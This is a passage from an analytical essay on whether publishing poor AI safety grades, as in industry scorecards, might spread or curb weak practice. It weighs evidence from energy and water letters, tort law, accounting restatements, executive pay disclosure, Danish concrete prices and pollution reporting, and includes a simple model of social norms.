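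Among households sent the competitive version, those told they ranked last used about 18 gallons a day more than control households that would have ranked last. Bhanot suggests that people who do badly in a contest become discouraged and stop trying. Coming first had no reliable effect. The last-place result is somewhat uncertain because it pools responses to as many as four letters per household, and earlier letters may have affected reactions to later ones. When Bhanot looked only at households with middling water use, which could come first or last depending on which neighbours they were compared with, the effect of coming last was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

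AI companies already compete, so a league table of them is more like the competitive letter than the neutral one. If they respond as these households did, the company in last place is more likely to give up than the leader is to slacken. Other research suggests that poor performers can also lower the performance of the rest. Bhanot cites an experiment by John and Norton on walkstations, which let people exercise at work. When people learned how little others used theirs, they exercised less themselves and converged on the level of the person who exercised least.

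### Is disapproval the answer?

The San Marcos experiment did not show that publishers can keep better performers from slackening by making clear that they disapprove of the poor average they report. The households that might have slackened got approval, and only the heavy users got disapproval, in the form of a sad face. Heavy users cut back by 0.50 kWh a day more with the sad face than without it, but the difference was not significant.

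*Isolating The Effect Of Injunctive Norms On Conservation Behavior* (Bhanot, 2021) provides better evidence that judgment helps. It describes a trial with more than 40,000 Californian households, designed to separate the effect of approval and disapproval from that of the other information in a report. Expressing a judgment encouraged people to save water and didn't put them off paying attention to later messages, even when the judgment was negative. So a publisher has good reason to say plainly that weak practice is unacceptable. But a message can improve behaviour on average without protecting the better performers, and Allcott's labels and the Italian company's thumbs had different results for that group.

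A leading AI company also gets a different message than a frugal household did. In San Marcos, a household earned a happy face just by doing better than average. A company with the top grade of C+ learns that it is ahead of everyone else and still not good enough. This could work better than simple approval, because the leader has no excuse to relax, or it could discourage the company that is trying hardest. None of these experiments tested the effect of such a mixed message.

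How people respond to a published average may depend on how much they already care. In the San Diego water experiment, showing the average with a face had little effect on people who felt a strong moral duty to save water, and most of the reduction in water use came from those who didn't. Similarly, a company whose leaders are convinced that safety matters may take little notice of a low industry average, whether or not the publisher condemns it.

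Another difference is that households save money by using less electricity than their neighbours, whereas AI companies have to pay for taking more precautions than their rivals. Companies may therefore be more tempted than households to fall back to a published average, and disapproval strong enough to stop households from using more electricity might not stop companies from taking fewer precautions.

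## How could a published comparison change what a company does?

Unlike the households in the energy and water trials, an AI company has competitors, employees and shareholders, and it can be sued over the conduct being compared. News that safety practice is weak could therefore change what it does in several ways, which would affect different companies and sometimes push in opposite directions. Except on the law, what follows is mostly reasoning rather than evidence.

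### Rivals, investors and staff

A company that doesn't know how much testing is enough may copy others, assuming they know something. A lawsuit over two coal barges lost in a storm in March 1928 offers a small example. According to the extracts in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a teaching brief on the case, the master of a tow heading north to New York received a weather report, saw his barometer falling and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three other tows followed him in. They had received the same or a similar report, but the court found that they took shelter partly because he had.

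The others copied the caution of a man who was acting on real information. If AI companies imitate for the same reason, they are likely to follow the rivals they consider best informed rather than the average company, and to do so mainly when there is little evidence about a precaution. News that a widely respected safety team skips a certain test would then do more damage than failing grades for companies that nobody looks up to. Companies are also likely to imitate less once someone shows that the test catches real problems.

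A company may also learn that carelessness goes unpunished. This could influence managers who know their safeguards are inadequate and care only about the consequences. If a company gets a failing grade and still keeps its customers, staff and funding, the next edition will worry its rivals less. A scorecard should therefore become less effective with each edition that nobody acts on, and one cancelled contract might do more to reverse this than harsher wording.

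Rivals that skip precautions can also release products sooner and charge less for them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that one company's irresponsible practices might have "a contagion effect" on its competitors by weakening their incentives to be careful. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a stronger version of this argument from Hermle and Leicht. They predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient, because the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

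A comparison adds to this pressure only if investors learn something from it, such as that the company they are funding spends months on tests its competitors skip. If cost is the main influence, companies are likely to drop expensive precautions that delay a release and keep cheap ones. An obvious place to look for evidence of this is the competitor clauses in some safety frameworks, which make safeguards depend on what rivals do.

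Contentment with being the best of a weak field should affect only the top company. A company can advertise first place about as effectively with a one-point lead as with a thirty-point lead, so if it cares mainly about its rank, it has reason to stay just ahead of the second company. Its effort would then rise when the second company catches up and fall when that company slips. Bhanot found no reliable effect of coming first among Californian water customers, but unlike companies, they had no product to advertise with their rank.

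Staff may push a company to do better by threatening to leave, but only if there is a better employer to go to. If every company does badly, engineers who care about safety may conclude that they were expecting too much. Staff will therefore probably respond more to differences between companies than to how well the field does overall. Some also take their concerns to investors. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that former OpenAI employees had warned investors in SpaceX, ahead of its stock-market listing, about xAI's poor safety record.

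### Common practice in court

In 1928, the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing barges on the New York route when their crews missed an evening forecast of stronger winds. The owner had supplied no radios, and the private sets on board weren't working. The tugs did not take shelter, and two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The owner could fairly say that tugs did not generally carry radios, because only one line equipped its fleet with them.

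In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable for lacking working radios. He accepted that what most people in a trade do is usually what care requires, but said that a whole trade can lag behind and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." Hand didn't need to go that far. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and one line had already installed them, so he could say that line was right and the others were "too slack."

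American courts still treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that following an industry standard almost never wins a case by itself, and that departing from one rarely loses it. Departing from a standard is still risky because courts treat it as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers, since courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product and so falls under stricter rules.

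A safety comparison could therefore help either side in a lawsuit. If no company runs a particular test, a defendant can use the comparison to argue that skipping it was normal. If one or two companies run it, a plaintiff can argue, as in the tugboat case, that the precaution was available and the others were careless. In court, the industry average may matter less than whether any company has taken the precaution. Publication would also make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about the problem.

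Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will give much weight to what AI companies customarily do, because custom deserves respect when it reflects long experience and AI practices are too new for that. Choi, writing in Lawfare in 2024, adds that reasonableness is a poor guide where experts disagree, and that long-standing efforts to define reasonable software development have not produced agreement. Standards can still come up at trial. In a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge let the company cite an engineering standard to show that its system required constant driver supervision. The jury had much else to consider and ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

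In medical malpractice cases, by contrast, the profession's customary practice does define the standard of care, and two legal scholars, Sharma and Choi, have suggested a professional standard for AI developers too. If courts adopted the medical rule unchanged, evidence that weak practice is universal could lower what the law requires of a company, as well as what the company expects of itself. But AI developers don't need a licence, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that courts mostly use the rule for self-regulating professions such as medicine, whose members need one and can lose it.

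Other legal writers would hold developers to an expert's standard without deferring to what most developers do. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares safety logs and risk assessments to the tugboats' radios and argues that developers have a duty to act on them because they are available. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an emerging baseline of risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). On this account, following accepted practice can help a developer rebut a charge of recklessness, but only if the practice stands up to "logical scrutiny."

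The legal route can raise standards over time. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how companies make voluntary commitments, the workable ones become best practice, and best practice then forms the basis of negligence suits. But Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find those risks. A company that expects a scorecard to be used against it in court may stop answering the survey behind it.

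Any effect through the courts will probably be slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then. The threat of liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### A simple model of the two norms

The following model is illustrative and not based on data. It leaves out most of the influences described so far to show how the descriptive and injunctive norms might combine.

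Suppose that safety runs from 0 to 100. A company would prefer level *a* if it ignored everyone else. It believes that the industry average is *m* and that others in the industry approve of level *J*. It dislikes being far from any of these, and it gives weight *w* to the average and *v* to the approved level, compared with a weight of 1 on its own preference. If its discomfort grows with the square of each distance, the best compromise is a weighted average:

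s = (a + w·m + v·J) / (1 + w + v)

Publication can change the company's beliefs about *m* and *J*. Writing Δ for a change, its safety level then moves by:

(w·Δm + v·ΔJ) / (1 + w + v)

Suppose a company gives each norm half the weight of its own preference, so *w* and *v* are both 0.5. It learns from the report that the average is 40, not 60 as it had believed. It also concludes from the report's condemnation that the approved level is 80, not 70. The lower average contributes 0.5 × −20 = −10 and the condemnation contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. Dividing the total of −5 by 2 gives a fall of 2.5 points. To break even, *J* would have to rise by 20 points instead of 10.

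How much *J* would have to rise to make up for the bad news depends on the weights. If the company cares twice as much about what rivals do as about what they approve of, *J* would have to rise by 40, which is impossible on this scale because it started at 70. If the company cares twice as much about approval, a rise of 10 is enough. If *v* is close to zero, as it was for Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators, no amount of condemnation would be enough.

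In the model, bad news also lowers the descriptive norm only if practice is worse than companies had believed. A company that already put the average at 40 learns nothing about *m*, so the condemnation raises its safety level by 2.5 points. A company that had assumed an average of 30 improves by 5 points.

This assumes that publication changes beliefs but not the weights. The Lagos messages, which increased bribery among pessimists without measurably changing their beliefs, may have raised *w* instead. Suppose the company that already believed the average was 40 has a preferred level of 60. If publication doubles its *w* to 1 and raises *J* to 80, its safety level falls from 57.5 to 56, even though it has learned nothing new about its rivals.

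When every company responds, the average moves. Suppose they all have the original weights of 0.5 and their preferred levels average 15. While they believe the average is 60 and others approve of 70, the true average is (15 + 30 + 35) / 2 = 40. A report reveals this and raises *J* to 80, so the average drops to 37.5. The next edition reveals the drop, and the average slips to about 36.9. It eventually settles at about 36.7, where companies' beliefs about each other are correct.

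At that point *m* equals the actual average. Substituting one for the other in the formula and writing *ā* for the mean preferred level gives:

(ā + v·J) / (1 + v)

The weight on rivals' behaviour affects how quickly the average settles and how closely companies bunch around it, but not where it ends up. The final average depends on what companies believe others approve of and what they want for themselves. With these weights, raising *J* by 10 points adds 3.3 to the final average, and raising *ā* by 10 adds 6.7.

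In this example, companies had been keeping safety higher because they falsely believed their rivals were careful. If the truth had come out without condemnation, leaving *J* at 70, the average would have settled at 33.3. The report therefore makes practice worse than if companies had stayed ignorant, but better than if they had learned the truth some other way, without the condemnation. Its effect depends as much on how long they would have stayed ignorant as on anything it contains.

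The model leaves out sanctions, competition and regulation, any of which could outweigh both norms. A legal minimum would stop a company from following the average below that minimum, and a large fine could make a company careful whatever it thought of its rivals. But if competition from careless rivals makes precautions less affordable, each company's preferred level of precaution falls along with the average, and a small initial drop can grow into a much larger one. The result that *w* drops out also depends on all companies having the same weights.

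### What condemnation reveals

The model treats the bad news and the condemnation as separate messages, but a reader may infer one from the other. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) analyses what people infer from the actions of an authority that knows more than they do, perhaps about how many people behave well or how much harm misbehaviour does. Each person in the paper's model decides whether to make a sacrifice that benefits others. They care about that benefit, about rewards and penalties, and about what their choice leads others to think of them.

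A heavy penalty can suggest that many people misbehave. Bénabou and Tirole write that strong incentives tend to convey that "society is rotten", which weakens good behaviour that depends on norms and trust. An authority that wants to show that good behaviour is common should therefore punish offenders less harshly than it otherwise would. But if it instead knows how much harm offenders do, it should punish them more harshly, to show that the harm is large. Executives could likewise read a harsh scorecard as a sign that weak safeguards are dangerous or that they are widespread, and only the first reading would make companies more careful.

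Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele in which pairs of players chose how much effort to put in and could face penalties for shirking. Effort rose when the experimenters imposed the penalties. But when a well-meaning third party who had watched the previous round chose to impose them, the penalties were also evidence that someone had seen shirking, and players who had been working hard became pessimistic about their partners and cut their own effort. An outside grader who has inspected every company is in much the same position as that third party. However, AI companies can read much of what the grader read, while the players knew only their own previous effort.

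Penalties can also lead people to expect more of each other. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, a penalty too mild to deter anyone had no effect when imposed from outside, but players contributed more to a common fund when they had voted for the penalty, largely because the votes led them to expect larger contributions from each other. A safety standard that companies endorse themselves might raise expectations in the same way.

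An authority can also publish what it knows about how people behave. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an authority that wants better behaviour discloses good news and conceals bad news. People understand this and take silence as a bad sign, so the more likely they think it is that the authority has the figures, the more it discloses. A publisher of AI grades therefore can't protect the norm just by withholding bad results, because companies that know the grading took place will suspect that the results were bad.

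The Future of Life Institute does publish bad news, but partly for policymakers and the public, whom the model doesn't include. An advocate of regulation might be tempted to exaggerate bad news for that audience, and companies could discount the grades for this reason. The model doesn't allow for exaggeration, because its authority can hide evidence but can't falsify it.

Bénabou and Tirole also give a reason why bad news might not lower standards. They find that misbehaving carries the most stigma when almost everyone behaves well, and that behaving well earns the most honour when almost nobody does. Social pressure is weakest in between, when both are common. If a company learns that half its rivals commission outside audits when it had thought nearly all did, it has less reason to be ashamed of skipping them. But if it learns that almost none do, it could stand out by commissioning one,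 provided that customers, recruits or legislators notice.

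## Has exposing misconduct at one company spread it to others?

Companies often have to admit publicly that they misreported their profits by issuing a restatement, which is a correction to their published accounts. This has given researchers thousands of chances to see how competitors react. If exposure spreads bad practice, more companies should start inflating their own profits after a competitor restates.

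### Restated profits

Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, tested whether companies begin manipulating their accounts after seeing that another company did so, which they call contagion. They used restatements by 2,376 companies between 1997 and 2008, leaving out corrections that raised a company's profits. Some of the remaining cases may have been honest mistakes.

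The main difficulty is that companies in the same industry face the same pressures. If sales fall, several may start inflating their profits at about the same time, and the first to be caught will seem to have inspired the others. Kedia and colleagues dealt with this by using the delay between the start of the manipulation and the restatement that exposed it, which averaged 2.6 years. A competitor that started during those years was probably responding to the same pressures, or had heard about the practice privately, perhaps through a shared auditor or board member. One that started after the restatement might have been copying.

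For each company in each year, the researchers calculated what share of its industry had restated in the previous 12 months and what share had begun manipulating in that time without yet admitting it. They then estimated how well each share predicted whether the company would begin manipulating too, after allowing for factors such as its debt and stock returns. They used companies that never restated as the comparison group.

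From 1997 to 2002, restatements predicted new manipulation. When 2.7 percent of companies in an industry had restated in the past year, a company in that industry was 15 percent more likely to begin manipulating in 1997–99, and 11 percent more likely in 2000–02, than a company in an industry where none had. The absolute increase was small, about three more companies in a thousand, because only 2.4 percent of companies began manipulating in an average year.

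Some details suggest that companies were learning from each other. Those that began manipulating their accounts tended to manipulate the same kind of account as the exposed company, such as revenue or expenses. Restatements by large companies predicted new manipulation, but those by small companies did not. The most severe 25% of restatements didn't predict it either, which Kedia and colleagues compare to people who may copy speeding but not murder. The pattern also appeared among companies in the same metropolitan area. Most of these were in different industries, so a slump in one industry can't easily explain it, though a shared auditor might.

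Restatements might only change who gets caught. After one company restates, auditors may look harder at similar accounts elsewhere and catch more of the companies that start manipulating, even if the number that start doesn't rise. Kedia and colleagues reply that companies would expect this scrutiny and avoid a trick that had become easy to detect. That is reasonable if managers calculate carefully, but Kedia and colleagues can't test it, because they count manipulators who were never caught as honest.

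### Did punishment stop the spread?

The most quoted finding is that misconduct did not spread when the exposed company faced a shareholder lawsuit or action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies. If the same were true of AI, publicizing weak safety practice would risk spreading it only when no lawsuit or regulatory action followed. The table gives the estimates behind this finding for companies in the same industry. A higher number means restatements more strongly predicted new manipulation.

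| Period | SEC acted | SEC did not act |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–99 | 29.5 (p = 0.33) | 12.7 (p = 0.01) |
| 2000–02 | 4.3 (p = 0.20) | 5.4 (p < 0.01) |
| 2003–05 | 7.8 (p = 0.25) | 1.9 (p = 0.40) |
| 2006–08 | 7.8 (p = 0.18) | 2.4 (p = 0.08) |

None of the estimates in the middle column is statistically significant, which is the basis for the claim. But in three of the four periods they are larger than the estimates for companies the SEC left alone. They are also very imprecise, because the SEC acted against only 291 of the 2,376 companies. The data are equally consistent with punishment stopping the spread and with punishment making no difference. The researchers report no test of whether the two columns differ, which they would need to tell these explanations apart. The San Marcos electricity study also lacked a test of this kind.

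Shareholders sued 507 of the companies, and the estimates for lawsuits are almost identical to those for SEC action, so they have the same weakness.

Kedia and colleagues also report that contagion stopped in 2003–05, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and returned in 2006–08, perhaps because the effect of tougher enforcement had faded, but their estimates make it hard to conclude that either happened. On the same scale as the table, the overall estimate is 2.7 for the first period and 3.1 for the second. Only the second is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

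### The re-examination

Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026), in *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, reproduced the 2015 result but found that it depends on design choices that affect how the key variables are measured. When they reduced the measurement error, the evidence strongly favoured a different account, in which competitors had been manipulating earnings at the same time as the exposed company and reported less aggressively after its restatement.

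The original design leaves room for this kind of error because it depends entirely on dates. Its measure of hidden manipulation counts only companies that began within the previous year. Companies hid their manipulation for 2.6 years on average, so the measure misses many that were still manipulating. It also misses companies that began at the same time, although a shared cause would produce simultaneous starts. In the 2015 paper's worked example, three of the nine companies in one industry begin on January 1, 2001, and none of them counts towards the others' totals. The example also mistakenly omits a company that had begun four months earlier from the count for its industry, though it includes that company in the count for its city.

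Errors like these matter because industries with many restatements also tend to have many hidden manipulators. If a study undercounts the hidden ones, it will attribute new manipulation to the restatements when shared pressures caused it. Even in the original results for 2000–02, each percentage point of hidden manipulation predicted new manipulation more strongly than each point of exposed manipulation did.

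The date a company gives for the start of its manipulation may also be wrong. If it admits only to the most recent part, it will appear to have started later than it did, possibly after a competitor's restatement. Kedia and colleagues doubt that companies would risk this, because being caught a second time would hurt them more.

The re-examination deserves more weight than the original because it reproduces the finding and identifies conditions under which it disappears. It also fits how investors react. Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008), in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, found that when a restatement hurt a company's shareholders, share prices also fell at other companies in the industry. The fall was steeper at companies with high accruals, meaning income or costs recorded before cash changes hands, which leave managers room for judgement. Lewis-Western and colleagues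 found that reporting became less aggressive particularly among companies that had used accruals most liberally. So the companies with most reason to fear investors' suspicion seem to have become more careful, though some of that change could be regression to the mean.

These studies give little support to the idea that exposing misconduct without punishing it leads to more misconduct. If restatements did not spread manipulation, the SEC had no spread to stop. Punishment may well still deter misconduct in its own right.

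Accounting is an imperfect guide to AI. In a restatement, a company reveals something it had hidden and admits to breaking accounting rules. A safety comparison mostly compiles what companies have already published, and much of the conduct it marks down is legal. If the 2015 study is right, its findings are worrying for AI, because the misconduct that spread was moderately bad, came from large companies and went unpunished. If the re-examination is right, exposure made competitors more careful, but they had to worry about auditors and suspicious investors, and an AI company with a poor safety grade may not.

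### Executive pay

Publishing chief executives' pay is closer to publishing safety grades than exposing misconduct is. High pay is legal, many people disapprove of it, and disclosure lets everyone compare companies. Reformers have hoped for nearly a century that exposure would embarrass boards into limiting pay.

The United States first required listed companies to disclose executive pay in 1934. Using newly digitised government records, Mas (2016), in *Does Disclosure affect CEO Pay Setting?*, found that disclosure did not broadly lower chief executives' pay. Despite popular outrage, their average pay rose relative to that of other top earners, and the pay gaps between chief executives narrowed. According to The San Juan Daily Star's *Does it help to know what CEOs earn*, the average rose mostly because lower-paid executives discovered that others earned more and pushed for raises.

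The rule came during the Great Depression, when much else was changing, and comparing executives with other top earners works only if the two groups' pay would otherwise have moved together. Another possible explanation is that disclosure burdens executives, who must be paid more to accept it, as in a theoretical model by Hermalin and Weisbach cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Enhanced Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?* But that would not obviously narrow the differences in executives' pay, so the narrowing fits better with the idea that they used each other's pay as a benchmark.

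Boards now do this formally by comparing their chief executive's pay with that at a group of companies they choose as comparable. This gives them an incentive to choose companies that pay well. Suppose ten comparable companies pay their chief executives $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. The median is $5.5 million, but a board that leaves out the three lowest payers gets a median of $7 million. If it pays that much, other boards then include the raise in their comparisons.

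In 2006, the SEC began requiring companies to name the companies they use as benchmarks for executive pay, which should have made it embarrassing to choose highly paid ones. Faulkender and Yang (2013), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, found that the practice continued. It intensified at companies with weak oversight, such as those with large or busy boards or few institutional investors, and at companies whose shareholders had complained. Ormazabal, Jochem and Rajamani found that companies increasingly choose each other as benchmarks, partly because of the disclosure rule. A board may have an honest reason for choosing a highly paid group, such as thinking its chief executive is unusually talented.

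Boards also respond to the specific figure that is published. Since 2018, American listed companies have had to report the ratio of their chief executive's pay to their median employee's. Biddle (2022) describes research from the University at Buffalo which found that chief executives' average total pay did not change, but that companies changed its mix, limiting components such as stock awards and perks that could produce bad headlines. An AI company could likewise improve on whatever a scorecard counts without becoming safer overall.

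One of the best-designed studies suggests the opposite. Between 1993 and 1996, the SEC moved companies in stages onto EDGAR, its electronic filing system, so companies that had not yet moved could serve as a comparison group. In *Does Enhanced Disclosure Curb CEO Pay?*, Babenko, Bennett and Wang found that after a company moved, press coverage of executive pay increased and its chief executive's total pay fell by 7 to 10 percent. The effect was stronger among the highest paid.

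These results may be compatible. The 1934 rule let executives see what their rivals earned, which many could not have known before. EDGAR made filings that were already public much easier for journalists to find, so it probably did more to inform outsiders than boards. If that explains the difference, it is encouraging for safety comparisons, which also collect scattered public information and put it in front of journalists and legislators. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies cover periods sixty years apart.

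Pay disclosure shows a simpler way that disclosure can affect behavior than by changing what people think is normal. It gave chief executives who already wanted more money an argument for getting it. In an AI company, a manager who wants to release a product sooner could use disclosure of rivals' safety practices in the same way. The company with the strictest safeguards is in the position of the underpaid chief executive, because it has the most to gain by pointing out that its rivals do less. It could also choose its comparison group, citing whichever two or three competitors skip an expensive test. But a chief executive benefits personally from a higher pay benchmark, while staff at a cautious AI company may not want to use the excuse.

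### Concrete prices in Denmark

Publishing information can also change how companies compete, without embarrassing anyone or giving anyone an argument. To strengthen competition, the Danish competition authority decided in 1993 to publish the actual prices that individual suppliers charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. They concluded that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase.

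They argue that publication weakened the incentive to undercut. A supplier that can offer a secret discount may win an order before its rivals know about it. If rivals can see the discount, they can match it, leaving the supplier with lower prices and no extra business. Each supplier can work this out for itself, so prices can rise without anybody meeting to fix them. This is a single case, and the explanation depends on ruling out other causes. But the logic applies wherever a few companies watch each other closely, and the most advanced AI companies are also few in number.

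An AI company might take extra precautions to attract cautious customers, much as a concrete supplier might cut its price. If a scorecard shows rivals what the company is doing and they quickly catch up, the advantage won't last, so the company has less reason to go first. However, copying a serious testing programme takes much longer than matching a price. Customers also can't see how carefully a company tests its models the way they can see the price of concrete, so without a scorecard, the extra precautions might not win the company any business.

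The Danish concrete case could even be a reason for optimism, depending on what AI companies want. The suppliers all did better when prices were high, but each was tempted to undercut the others, and publishing prices made that temptation easier to resist. If AI companies would all rather be careful, and cut corners only because they fear that others will, then publishing what everyone does could help them hold back. But if they would all rather spend as little as possible, publication could reassure them that nobody is about to raise the standard. Grades would also have to be precise and frequent enough to show when a company had changed its behaviour, and a letter grade published twice a year shows this much less clearly than a price does.

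## Did publishing pollution and accident records raise standards?

Governments have long published how much companies pollute and how often they break safety rules, usually without grading them. If bad news about an industry lowers its standards, companies with good records should do worse once they can see how poor the others' records are. This could happen even if the average improved. Suppose five plants have 10 violations a year each and five have 2, and that after publication the bad plants fall to 6 while the good ones rise to 3. The average drops from 6 to 4.5, even though half the plants have got worse. So we need to know whether the companies that were already better than most got worse.

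### Shaming one workplace to reach its neighbours

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety rules, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA opened one release that year by suggesting that a Georgia poultry plant with $73,275 in fines was not committed to protecting its workers. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

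Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to study how other employers reacted. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so whether a fine fell just above or just below it was close to chance. Press releases were 24 percentage points more likely for fines just above it. At other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a press release led to 1.68 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years, a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.3. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections.

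The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the number of violations there were to prevent. Among all workplaces within 50 kilometres, the estimate is steadier and smaller, at 0.66 fewer violations, or about 30 percent. The injury figures need even more caution. In a 2017 draft, Johnson found that serious accidents near a workplace fined just above the cutoff fell by about half. But the share of workplaces with a press release was only about 20 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. If the releases caused the whole fall, each one would have prevented more than twice as many accidents as normally happened.

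When a neighbour's fine was just above the cutoff, the share of inspections that found any violation was 8 points lower than the usual 71 percent. The share that found more than four violations fell by 4 points from 15 percent, a larger drop in proportion. If many careful employers had relaxed after reading about a dangerous neighbour, inspectors would have found violations at more workplaces that would otherwise have been clean. These results are the most direct evidence against slippage in any of these studies, but they combine all the neighbours. Neither Johnson's draft nor the published appendix splits workplaces by past record, so some clean ones could have slipped while a larger number of bad ones improved.

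The press releases also gave employers little reason to think that violations were normal. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to fines above the cutoff, so a release made its target look exceptionally bad. Most AI safety comparisons, by contrast, present weak practice as typical. Johnson's result is good evidence that condemning a named offender can improve the conduct of others, but weaker evidence of what happens when nearly everyone is an offender.

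### New readers for old records

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the rule mainly put them in front of investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered, and found that safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11 percent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the study that covered 151 registered owners and found that injuries fell by 13 percent.

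Productivity also fell. That is a drawback, but it suggests that the mines changed how they worked, because better paperwork alone would not have slowed them down. Investors seem to have reacted to the disclosures. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39 percent of its value on average when it disclosed an order about imminent danger at one of its mines.

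The 11 percent fall is an average, so it doesn't show whether the safest mines became less safe. The comparison may also be skewed, because unregistered owners could read the financial reports too. If news of their rivals' violations had made them more careless, the registered mines would have looked better by comparison, and the harm would have appeared as a benefit of disclosure. This risk is probably small here, because the records were public before the rule, but it affects any study in which the comparison group can see what the others publish. Johnson's design largely avoids it, because most of the comparison workplaces had no press release nearby to react to.

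Since the late 1990s, American drinking water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for their customers that includes any violations of water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, puts the fall in severe health violations at 40 to 57 percent.

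Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with 46,900 suppliers across the country. Suppliers serving up to 500 people need to provide the report only on request. Larger ones must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those serving 10,000 or more must mail it. The researchers matched suppliers above each threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed. Disclosure cut health violations by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted at least the four years they examined. Mailing the report had no reliable extra effect, so the Massachusetts result may not hold elsewhere.

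These data would barely show a decline among the better suppliers. Suppliers broke a health standard in only about 7 percent of the years studied, so doing better than average meant having no violations. A supplier with exceptionally clean water could have let it deteriorate almost to the legal limit without a violation, and Baker and colleagues had no measurements of the contaminants. The reports are also a poor test of whether norms spread, because each one describes the customers' own supplier without comparing it with others.

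A study from Ohio shows that violations can fall much more than pollution does. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* examined a rule that required facilities to put up visible signs wherever they discharged pollution into water. Their violations fell by about a third, but their total discharges fell by only about 8 percent. A facility slightly over the limit can eliminate a violation with a small cut in its discharges.

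### Plants that could see their rivals' emissions

The closest parallel to an AI safety comparison is a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that lets companies see how their greenhouse gas emissions measure up to those of competitors. In 2010, the EPA began requiring thousands of industrial facilities to report their emissions, often for individual boilers and furnaces, and it published the first figures in January 2012. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions for years. After the EPA published its figures, emissions from the American facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to those from the Canadian ones.

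Tomar checked whether emissions fell because facilities moved production abroad or produced less. The cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move production abroad, such as cement, and emissions also fell relative to an estimate of how much each facility produced. The main weakness is the comparison group of Canadian facilities, which supplied only about a tenth of the observations and none in many industries. Tomar also left out power plants and all of California, because other rules already affected their emissions.

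The programme set no limit on emissions, and it let every manager see what was normal in the industry. If publishing an average leads good performers to do worse, we would expect to see it here. The gap between high and low emitters within an industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent, depending on the measure. A gap like this can shrink because the dirtiest plants clean up, which would be an improvement, or because the cleanest ones start to pollute more, which would not.

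Tomar therefore ranked facilities against others in the same industry and state by their carbon dioxide emissions relative to output. In 2012, the dirtiest cut their emissions by about 3 percentage points more than the cleanest. The 2010 figures, the only ones managers could see in 2012, predicted these cuts, while the unpublished 2011 figures did not. This suggests that the pattern was not just regression to the mean. When the analysis includes both years' figures, the 2010 result meets only the lenient threshold of p < 0.10 in the full sample, but it is much stronger among the dirtier half of facilities.

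Tomar gives no separate estimate for the cleaner half, so we can't tell from the 3-point difference whether the cleanest facilities cut their emissions a little, left them unchanged or let them rise. The one indirect clue is that between 2010 and 2013, facilities' industrial processes became 6.3 percent more similar to those of their cleaner peers and 3.4 percent less similar to those of their dirtier peers. Clean plants drifting towards the average would have had the opposite effect. However, this test had no Canadian comparison, and it averages over facilities of every kind.

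The results suggest that managers used the data to learn what better plants were doing, which is how one would hope a comparison works. But burning less fuel saves a plant money, just as using less electricity does for a household, whereas copying a rival's longer testing programme would raise an AI company's costs.

### How much toxic pollution really fell?

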